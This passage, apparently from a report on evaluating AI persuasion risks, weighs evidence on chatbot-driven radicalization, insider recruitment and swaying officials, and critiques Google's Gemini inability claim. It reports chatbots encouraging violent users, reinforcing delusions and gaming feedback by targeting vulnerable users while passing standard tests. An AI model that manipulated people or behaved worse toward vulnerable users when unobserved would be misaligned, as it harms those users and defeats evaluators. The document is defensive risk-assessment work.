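Even willingness to take political action may not reliably predict violence. Moskalenko and McCauley (2009), in *Measuring Political Mobilization*, asked American and Ukrainian students and a representative panel of Americans how ready they were for legal activism and for illegal or violent action. The two kinds of readiness were correlated but distinct, and the data gave only mixed support to the popular "conveyor belt" idea that activism leads to violence. The study measured stated intentions, so it can't show who would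 act. Still, its findings are a reason not to treat the petition signatures that Hackenburg and colleagues counted as a mild form of radicalization.

### One user in a million

If a chatbot led one user in a million to commit violence, a billion users would produce 1,000 attackers. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to an interview with an OpenAI executive reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

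No experiment of the usual size would detect this. Even if those people moved the full 100 points on an opinion scale, they would raise the average by only 0.0001 points. A study with 4,000 participants has a 0.4 percent chance of including one of them, and the British study with 76,977 participants had a 7 percent chance. By the 3/n rule, researchers would need three million participants, none of whom became violent, to show that the rate is below one in a million.

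The rate is invented, and known incidents suggest that the real one is lower. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. If only a tenth of ChatGPT's users live there, that is about one plot for every 11 million of them. AI very probably didn't cause all of these plots, which would make the rate lower still, but investigators may have missed its part in others. A rate of one in ten million would still mean 120 attackers among ChatGPT's users worldwide.

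The rate would be much higher among people at risk. If one user in 10,000 is already drawn to violence and a chatbot leads one in 100 of those to commit it, the overall rate is again one in a million. A study of only about 300 people from that group could rule out a rate above 1 percent if none of them committed violence. But that study would be unethical, so the available experiments test milder beliefs in people at much less risk.

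### An experiment on conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory by text with an AI instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

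| Model | Participants | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of a group of 1,272 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Part of the same group | +16.1 | −25.3 |
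| Grok 4 | Part of the same group | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it, because it mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. The result therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 could promote conspiracy theories if it complied.

Large changes away from the theory were more common than large changes toward it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 7 percent of participants moved at least 40 points toward the theory when the AI argued for it, and 16 percent moved at least 40 points away when it argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. The scale may also explain part of the gap. Participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60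 couldn't rise by 40 points.

Some of the 7 percent may have misread the question, and the experiments had no control group to show how many. The researchers left one out because people in earlier studies who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic showed essentially no change in belief.

Instructing the AI to be accurate cut its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds. In 15 percent of the conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory, and often argued against it once it began listing facts. When it did promote the theory, it had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect. A developer can cite this as evidence that a safeguard works, but not that the model is unable to promote the theories, because an attacker would delete the instruction.

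After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a new chatbot rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. But the correction came minutes after the deception, from a chatbot that had the full transcript. A recruiter would not arrange such a correction, and a person looking for confirmation might not sit through it.

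Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, belief rose by more than 20 points on the belief scale, but the share willing to post in its favor rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If people hesitate to post about a new belief, a shift in belief is poor evidence that they would kill for it.

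The participants poorly represented people at risk of violence. To compare the two directions fairly, the researchers admitted only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, which excluded the committed believers a recruiter would most want to find. The average age was 59 in the first two experiments and in the high forties in the others. Participants typically sent four or five messages in a conversation lasting five to ten minutes. By contrast, the man in the best-documented court case exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot in just over three weeks.

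Some participants in the experiments were easier to move than others. The researchers estimated how far apart a person's belief would end up if the AI argued for the theory rather than against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI moved further, and frequent users moved less. Politics, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. As in the eight-week chatbot experiment, such differences could help a recruiter choose a group but not find the one user in a million.

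### Small groups of susceptible users

A chatbot might learn to identify susceptible people without anyone instructing it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, including violence and drug abuse. When only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, it learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

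Other language models played all the users, and their background descriptions contained clues about how gullible they were. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce this behavior, but not how often it happens or whether real people would act on the encouragement. It also reveals a weakness in persuasion tests, because a test on paid volunteers who show no signs of vulnerability will not detect that a model treats vulnerable people worse.

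Data from real use cover far more people than any experiment. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 1.2 billion users, that rate would mean 840,000 people a week. OpenAI cautions that a detector for something so rare raises many false alarms. If the true rate were one in 10,000, six false alarms among the other 9,999 users would raise the estimate to 0.07 percent.

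*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The researchers consider these figures a probable lower bound, because people don't always come back to report what they did.

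Neither company measured radicalization. Psychosis is different from extremism, and the distorted beliefs in the Claude conversations were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Sharma and colleagues also filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so they may have excluded people who were planning an attack.

In these conversations, users most often sought out the distorted belief themselves and built on each reply. In some severe cases, Claude told people over dozens of exchanges that relatives or intelligence agencies really were persecuting them. A belief like that could give someone a reason for violence, and Claude didn't have to win an argument to strengthen it. Experiments in which an AI argues for an assigned position don't test for this kind of influence.

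### Chatbots in court cases

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty, and the judge set out the evidence in detail (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021. Hilliard accepted that Chail had applied for military and police jobs that year partly to get close to the royal family. Chail bought the crossbow on November 9 and didn't join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until December 2, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

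The chatbot may have helped Chail persist with his plan. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his companion, which he named Sarai, according to BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He told it that he was an assassin, and on December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. The chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Another thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard reported both opinions but did not rule on how much the chatbot had contributed. He found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack and believed that he would be reunited with Sarai after death.

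The chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. On December 11 it had told him that his purpose was to live. He later told police he gave himself up because he remembered this, and Hilliard accepted that explanation.

In most of the newer cases, the evidence concerns planning, and someone who asks for help with a plan has usually already decided to act. ICCT looked specifically for operational uses of AI, so its eleven plots are little evidence about persuasion. Small Wars Journal (2025) found from its own database that plotters had used AI to learn about explosives, picture the attack and refine their tactics. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* describes a man who got guidance on explosives and tactics from ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, and a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at a school in Finland and had allegedly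 used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan.

A woman injured in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the attack (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to murder him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). That case concerns a marriage rather than a political cause. These are allegations, not court findings, but the lawsuits may uncover full chat logs, which would show whether the user or the chatbot raised the idea of violence.

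### Would they have acted anyway?

A developer can object that people like Chail would have become violent even without a chatbot. The dates in his case partly support this, and many lone attackers acted before chatbots existed.

Collecting more cases won't show whether chatbots lead people to violence, because investigators start with people who became violent and then check whether they had used a chatbot. About one person in seven worldwide uses ChatGPT in a given week. Even if it had no effect on violence, roughly one attacker in seven would be a user, and probably more, since attackers tend to be young and young people use it more.

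A better test would compare similar people who used different versions of a chatbot. Companies update their models often and could give a safer version to a randomly chosen half of users first, whereas nobody could ethically assign half of them to a recruiter. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update made unsatisfactory replies 65 to 80 percent less common in conversations related to mental health. If agreeable replies push people toward violence, fewer users of the safer version should become violent.

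Attacks are so rare that even this comparison could miss a real effect. Suppose one in a million users of the safer version would attack someone within a year, and the old version raises that rate by 10 percent. With 600 million users in each group, there would be about 600 attacks among users of the safer version and 660 among users of the old one. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 11 even if the versions were equally safe. If the old version doubled the rate, the difference would be easy to detect.

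The company could instead count something more common, such as messages in which a user describes a plan to hurt someone. If one in 10,000 users of the safer version sent such a message and the old version raised that rate by 10 percent, 50 million users in each group would be more than enough to detect the difference (5,000 senders against 5,500). But people may confide less in a chatbot that pushes back. The company would need to check a sample of these users against police or court records to learn whether fewer of them were dangerous or they had just stopped telling the chatbot about their plans.

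Even someone who would have attacked anyway might kill more people with a chatbot's help. That harm comes from advice on weapons and tactics, so it needs a separate threat model, and evidence about persuasion can't rule it out.

### What a developer should report

Developers and reviewers should give incidents and usage data more weight than average effects when assessing this threat. A useful report would state how many users the company flagged for violent plans, how many of those flags human reviewers confirmed, and whether the users intended violence before they first talked to the model or only afterward. Logs can reveal a plan before anyone gets hurt. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged a Florida man who had described in detail how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. Police arrested him, and he pleaded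 guilty. He wasn't a political extremist, but the same monitoring could detect one.

Usage data can disprove an inability argument more easily than they can support one. The data come from models with their safeguards on, so the argument fails if the logs show a model drawing people into violence even then. An absence of such cases is weaker evidence, because the safeguards may have prevented them, and an attacker could remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. The developer of such a model usually has no logs from people who run it on their own machines, so it has to rely on police and court records. These can take years to appear. Chail, for example, received his sentence 21 months after his arrest.

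## Recruiting an insider or swaying an official

Recruiting an insider and swaying an official can each succeed by influencing one person, but only the recruiter can choose that person. The evidence on both threats is better than the evidence on radicalization because governments have prosecuted spies for decades and researchers have run randomized experiments on serving officials.

### Who makes the first move

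Most Americans who spy offer their services. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, compared 209 people who committed espionage or related offenses. Among 66 who started in 1990 or later, 39 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16. That last group makes up about a quarter of the recent cases, down from 39 percent of those that began between 1947 and 1979.

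This is somewhat reassuring for AI developers. A more persuasive model would not have created those 39 cases, because volunteers need a buyer rather than someone to persuade them. But professional recruitment may be rare partly because it takes so much of an intelligence officer's time. An officer who has to take each prospect to dinner can cultivate only a few at a time, and an AI that can hold many conversations at once would loosen that limit.

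Herbig's data can't supply a success rate, because they leave out everyone who turned a recruiter down and every spy whom nobody caught.

### Money, loyalty and grievance

Herbig also recorded each person's strongest motive, such as "divided loyalties" (putting another country or cause ahead of the United States) or "ingratiation" (wanting to please somebody).

| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
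|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement, usually about a job | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Blackmail is much rarer in real espionage than in spy fiction. Coercion was nobody's main motive after 1979, and it played even a minor part in only two of the cases since 1990. Money and grievance together account for just over half of those recent cases, and two-thirds of them involved more than one motive. These are judgments from published sources, and for some spies the only evidence was their own later justifications.

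Opinion experiments reproduce almost none of the conditions that lead insiders to spy. They don't offer participants money to break the law, or select people who hate their employer or have family in the country that wants the secret. Divided loyalty seems to be the motive that argument is most likely to influence, but Herbig attributes its rise partly to more people with foreign ties holding sensitive jobs, and those ties existed before any recruiter made contact.

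Recruiters also rarely start by asking for a crime. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who worked for a Chinese contact, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen in 2006. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and suggested that he could become a partner in a consulting firm. Kuo first asked for public reports, and later for restricted or classified ones. Bergersen believed the documents were going to Taiwan, so Kuo didn't have to change Bergersen's opinion of China.

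Kuo's other source, the retired Air Force officer James Fondren, began by writing opinion papers for $800 to $1,500 each. After he returned to government work, some of his papers contained secrets.

A test that asks for a drastic act after one conversation may underestimate what a patient recruiter can do. If a recruiter makes five increasingly serious requests, and half of the remaining people agree each time, about 3 percent will agree to all five. A developer who tests only the final request on strangers might see no successes.

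### Thousands of job adverts

Intelligence services now take the early steps of recruitment online. In 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alert about Chinese military intelligence. The Canadian agency's announcement, CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), identifies the targets as current and former government and military staff and others with access to privileged information. ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* describes how the recruiters advertise bogus jobs for foreign policy or defense analysts on sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork, then press candidates for information that isn't public. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* mentions thousands of adverts.

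After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an investigation of Chinese repression abroad, its reporters received suspicious offers that look much like the one that drew in Fondren. ICIJ's *Transnational repression* describes a supposed risk consultancy that offered $300 per article plus unlimited bonuses.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, earlier warned of more than 10,000 approaches to staff in nearly every government department and in key industries. Many of those staff are thought to have engaged with the fake profiles at first, according to BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. City AM's *MI5 warned Whitehall China uses LinkedIn to spy on MPs* gives a later figure of more than 20,000 individuals, though it may count approaches rather than people. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament that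 recruiters were also contacting them "at scale", according to Hui (2025), *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*.

None of these accounts includes the number of people who handed over secrets. If it was ten out of 20,000, the recruiters would have ten spies, but their success rate would be one in 2,000. An experiment that counted recruits would show an average effect of 0.05 percentage points, and researchers would need about 6,000 failures in a row to rule out that success rate.

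Adverts also help the recruiter find targets without knowing in advance who has debts. Someone who is short of money or tired of the job is more likely than a contented colleague to answer an advert for well-paid analysis.

### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

In the months before May 2025, Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, caught and fired customer support agents who were collecting internal information they didn't need for their work. On May 11, an attacker emailed the company, claimed to have customer data and demanded $20 million in Bitcoin. Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker* (2025) reports that Coinbase then concluded the agents had all been part of one campaign, in which attackers approached its overseas support staff and bribed some of them.

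Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase refused to pay the ransom and expected the breach to cost $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025, its chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

This was a pool threat, since the attackers could use any agent with access to the data. The agents seem to have been persuaded mostly by money. If the attackers had paid ten agents $10,000 each, the bribes would have cost $100,000, or half a percent of the ransom they demanded. Eloquence adds little to an offer like that, and the offer is no less tempting when it comes from a model that scores low on an opinion test.

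The case also suggests that detecting an attack doesn't always end it. Coinbase fired the agents it caught, but for a time it didn't realize they were part of a single campaign.

### What AI adds for a human recruiter

A recruiter can use AI to search profiles, draft and translate messages, and keep up many conversations, and still make the illegal offer in person. Scam compounds already divide the work this way. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that algorithmic tools can now pick the right users out of large data sets and tailor content to them, and that social media has made finding informants much easier. It seems right about the search, but it doesn't measure how many more people agree to spy.

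Researchers could measure the early steps of recruiting an insider without asking anybody to commit a crime. Professional headhunters, half of them using the model, could work from the same list of people for the same number of hours and try to fill genuine, harmless consulting jobs. Researchers would then compare how many people per hour agreed to a paid assignment with each group. This would test whether one recruiter with the model can sign up as many people as ten without it, though not how many of those people would later betray an employer.

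A company could also send its own staff fake recruiting messages, as many already do with phishing emails, and count both replies and reports to security. A message can't recruit more people than answer it, so if 3 percent of 200 employees reply, it could recruit at most six. That limit is too high to rule out a leak, but it is firmer than any limit an opinion score provides.

The reporting rate matters just as much. Suppose one approach in 1,000 succeeds, 200 employees have access, and the recruiter has to stop as soon as anyone reports an approach.

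| Share of approaches that employees report | Recruiter's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

A developer can count employees' reporting habits in its favor, as it can companies' payment rules, but it should use the reporting rate for messages that look like ordinary job offers, which employees have little reason to report. It should also consider attackers who continue under a different name after being reported.

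### Experiments on serving officials

Someone who wants to sway an official's decision usually has to rely on arguments, information and access. Researchers have tested all three on real officials, though with human persuaders.

The most encouraging result for a persuader comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide personal power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and 37.9 percent of those invited came. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters.

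Attending the session raised the share that did so by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7 percent in the control group. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Among everyone invited, including those who did not attend, the gain was about 4 points.

The conditions were favorable because the letters are cheap and uncontroversial, they bring in revenue that mayors want, and an organization the mayors trusted ran the session. The result shows that 45 minutes of good information can change what some officials do more than a year later, but it provides little evidence about decisions that would harm the official or the public.

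Lobbyists did worse in American state legislatures. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments with three real lobbyists, who briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills the lobbyists cared about.

| Experiment | Legislators | Method | Outcome | Lobbyist's effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 81 | Meetings in person | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 |
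| Education funding, 2016 | 210 | Emails | Tweeting support | −1.4 |
| Education funding, 2017 | 206 | Emails and letters | Tweeting support | −0.9 |
| Student aid, 2018 | 196 | Emails | Tweeting support | 0.0 |

None of these effects differs reliably from zero. In the first three experiments, the margins of error allow a true gain of at most 1 to 3 points, depending on the experiment. The fourth is less informative because no legislator in either group tweeted support. Public tweets may also not reflect what lobbyists achieve in private or while a bill is still being drafted.

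In the first experiment, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. However, the staffer happened to brief legislators on more popular bills. After the researchers adjust for this, the effect falls to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could be due to chance. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. That is plausible, and an earlier experiment with the same staffer found an effect similar to the unadjusted one.

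The experiments left out some of the people an attacker would most want to influence. The second excluded party leaders because the lobbyist insisted on contacting them rather than leaving it to a random draw. The fourth excluded chamber leaders and holders of key committee posts.

Getting access to an official is a separate obstacle. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political organization tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members, who were campaign donors. When it revealed that the visitors were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often. A chatbot can't gain access by donating, but a lobbyist who uses a chatbot may be able to.

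### Do officials think like online volunteers?

Most AI persuasion experiments recruit members of the public online, so they don't show whether officials respond differently. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at development bank workshops and offices. About 84 were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a program would raise school enrollment, saw the results of new studies and estimated again.

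The policymakers gave the new results about as much weight as online workers did. Researchers and aid staff gave them about 0.16 less weight, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the results) to 1 (adopting them completely). Policymakers were also more confident than researchers in their initial estimates, despite knowing less about the programs. Participants as a whole gave more weight to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise a study was. A persuader could exploit both habits by presenting encouraging results from imprecise studies.

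This gives some, but limited, reason to apply results from online volunteers to officials. The policymakers were program officers and mid-level government staff, not ministers, and the programs in this part of the survey were hypothetical, with nobody's career or party at stake. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are very reluctant to change their beliefs and look for reasons to justify their original choices. In a separate experiment on childhood programs, Hjort and colleagues found that about a quarter of Brazilian officials didn't change their estimates after seeing a study. Officials probably respond like the public on unfamiliar technical questions but resist persuasion more on questions where they have already taken a side.

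### From one official to a majority

The number of officials an attacker has to win over is the number of votes the decision rule requires minus the votes the proposal already has. In a 99-seat chamber, like the one in Camp and colleagues' first experiment, a majority is 50 votes, so a bill with 45 supporters needs five more.

The table shows the chance of winning if each opponent has a 4 percent or a 10 percent chance of switching. These rates are based on the sizes of the effects of the staffer and the mayors' session, though neither experiment measured votes. The calculation assumes that opponents decide independently and that no supporter drops out.

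| Decision rule | Switches needed | Chance at 4% each | Chance at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 1 of 1 | 4% | 10% |
| Two officials must both sign | 2 of 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Committee of nine, 4 for and 5 against | 1 of 5 | 18% | 41% |
| Committee of nine, 2 for and 7 against | 3 of 7 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Chamber of 99, 49 for and 50 against | 1 of 50 | 87% | Over 99% |
| Chamber of 99, 45 for and 54 against | 5 of 54 | 6% | 64% |
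| Chamber of 99, 40 for and 59 against | 10 of 59 | 0.01% | 7% |

A large chamber can be as vulnerable as a single official. When a bill is one vote short, persuading any one of 50 opponents is enough, so the threat resembles insider recruitment. A modest improvement in persuasion also matters far more under some rules than others. Raising the chance of persuading each person from 4 to 10 percent makes success 2.5 times as likely with one official, but about ten times as likely in the chamber that is five votes short.

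An attacker's chances also depend on whether they want to pass a decision or block it. If a committee of nine can act only unanimously, turning one member is enough to block a decision. With a 4 percent chance of turning each member, the attacker has a 31 percent chance of turning at least one.

Real legislators don't decide independently. Most vote with their party, which makes the attacker's task harder than the table suggests. But if members follow their leader, the attacker may need to influence only the leader, which would make even a vote of 99 people a named-person threat.

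### Busy officials and their advisers

Ministers have positions they have defended in public, staff who check claims, and opponents who look for mistakes. They also have far more decisions than they can study, so they rely on advice.

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (2024), Vivalt, Coville and KC asked 172 government officials and aid staff to choose between pairs of hypothetical school programs, to measure how much a recommendation influences them. The officials would accept a program that raised enrollment by 5.4 points less if a local expert recommended it, which is about as much as a typical cash transfer program raises enrollment. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 3 points. The estimate for officials and aid staff together was 3.9 points and more precise.

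Advisers give an attacker other ways to reach an official. Suppose a direct approach to a minister works 10 percent of the time. The minister also has six advisers. The attacker has a 10 percent chance of winning over each one, and each adviser who is won over has a 30 percent chance of changing the minister's decision. The chance of success through the advisers is then about 17 percent. Other advisers would often object to an important decision, which would lower that chance, but they are less likely to notice a routine one.

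Some officials already take advice from chatbots. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Records released in March 2025 showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. None of these examples shows that AI has changed an official's decision.

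An attacker who controls a chatbot gains access to an official when the official asks it about a pending decision. Such an exchange is more like the openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week study than like the secretly slanted assistant, which seldom had a chance to persuade. An official may ask dozens of these questions, and each slanted answer would look like routine help. Checking the answers with human staff or another company's model would make a slant easier to detect.

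### Messages from a false colleague

Impersonation lets an attacker exploit an official's trust in someone else. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. In September 2024 a caller posing on video as Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, spoke with Senator Ben Cardin, who became suspicious of the questions and ended the call.

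Neither attempt is known to have achieved its aim. Even if all five of the Rubio impostor's approaches failed, five is too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 45 percent. As with payment fraud by impersonation, a drill would test this threat better than an opinion experiment, by counting how many officials answer a sensitive request before checking who sent it.

### One official and a pool of 200

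The average opinion shift among online volunteers is most useful for judging the risk that an attacker will sway an official who firmly opposes what the attacker wants. If the average shift is 5 points and no one moved backward, at most 10 percent of volunteers can have moved at least 50 points, so an official who resembles them and would need to move that far probably won't be persuaded. But up to half of them could have moved at least 10 points, so the same average offers little reassurance about an official who is close to undecided, as many are on technical questions.

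The experiment's average is close to useless for judging insider recruitment. A recruiter chooses whom to approach. The recruiter can also offer money and build up to the crime in small steps, and the experiment includes neither.

Evidence that few people can be persuaded is more reassuring about a single official than about a large group of employees, because the attacker chooses the official for the office they hold, not for how easily they give in. Suppose 1 percent of people would always agree to a request and everyone else would always refuse. If officials are like other people, the chance that a particular minister would agree is 1 percent, and asking again doesn't raise it. The chance that a group of 200 employees includes at least one person who would agree is 87 percent.

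The amount of testing differs just as much. A developer needs about 60 failures in a row with similar people to show that one approach to one official has at most a 5 percent chance of success. For 200 approaches to different employees, keeping the chance of even one success to 5 percent means each approach must succeed less than 0.026 percent of the time, and showing that takes about 11,700 failures in a row. The difference shrinks if any of 50 officials could make the decision, or if the attacker already knows that the one in charge is deep in debt.

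A trial with 60 officials is feasible, since Hjort and colleagues ran an experiment on 1,818 mayors. But a developer shouldn't expect all 60 attempts to fail if the request is easy, because about one in ten of the mayors who attended the session adopted the policy as a result. If one person can approve something that looks harmless and useful, an inability argument will probably fail, and requiring a second signature would reduce the risk more than lowering the model's persuasion score.

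## Checking a published inability claim and writing a better one

A reviewer can check Google's claim about Gemini 3 Pro in some detail because the company published its threshold, its test design and, in a later paper, the raw counts from a larger test. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had built new tests for it, some with human participants. Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro has "some ability to influence user beliefs and behaviors" but falls short of the threshold.

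If a model reaches a threshold, Google has to add safeguards and write a safety case before releasing it.

### The test of Gemini 3 Pro

All 610 participants lived in Britain. The chatbot had a list of manipulative tactics it could use and instructions to win people over to a position. Google used odds ratios to compare the chatbot group with the flashcard group. If 40 people in 100 sign a petition, the odds of signing are 40 to 60. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds in one group are twice those in the other.

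The finding that Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro is only weak evidence that it is no more persuasive. If 421 people talked to each model and about 40 percent of them signed, chance could produce a gap of 6 or 7 percentage points, so the test would miss a real improvement of 5 points about two times in three. Even if Gemini 3 Pro is no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is safe only if Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe.

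Google doesn't state what odds ratio would have set off its alert, so a reader can't judge how large the safety margin was.

The flashcards are easier to defend as a comparison. The framework counts only the harm added relative to a world without generative AI, and in that world a campaign might well send leaflets, which are similar to flashcards. But an intelligence service would send a recruiter, so the right comparison for espionage is a skilled person.

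### The larger study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with the same model in Britain, the United States and India. A third of the participants read cards, a third talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, and a third talked to one that was also told to use manipulative tactics. The table compares this last group with the people who read cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI told to manipulate | Could the gap be chance? |
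|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: crossed to the promoted side, among those who began on the other | 31% | 49% | No |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 40% | No |
| Policy: gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | Yes |
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund, among those who began with the other | 35% | 65% | No |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their chosen investments | 52% | 62% | No |
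| Finance: asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 20% | Yes |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement, among those who began with the other | 46% | 55% | No |
| Health: gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 11% | Yes |

The AI changed what people said they preferred much more than it changed what they did. In the policy experiments, it added about 18 percentage points to the share who changed sides and fewer than 3 to the share who donated. A person who went from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as having changed sides, the same as one who went from 5 to 95.

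Results in one setting predicted results in another poorly. The AI did best in finance and worst in health. On policy and health questions, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen a view they already held, but more likely to sign up for something or give money. Google based its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro on British participants alone, so it could have missed a difference like this.

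Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses manipulation at much greater length than the earlier report, with separate sections on threat models, efforts to bring out the model's full ability, and independent testing. As with the earlier report, a reviewer should ask who took part, what they did, and which threats the result covers.

### The five threats against this evidence

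| Threat | Closest thing the studies measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation by text message | Changing sides on a policy | Bounded, once reply rates are known |
| Election manipulation through a slanted assistant | Nothing | Silent |
| Radicalization | Harmful responses to test prompts | Silent on ability |
| Insider recruitment | Giving up a few pounds | Silent |
| Fraud in bulk | Staking a bonus on invented funds | Not ruled out, and some evidence against inability |
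| Fraud against one high-value target | Nothing | Silent |
| Swaying an official who is nearly undecided | Changing sides on a policy | Not ruled out |
| Swaying an official who is firmly opposed | Changing sides, at an unknown distance | Silent without the full distribution |

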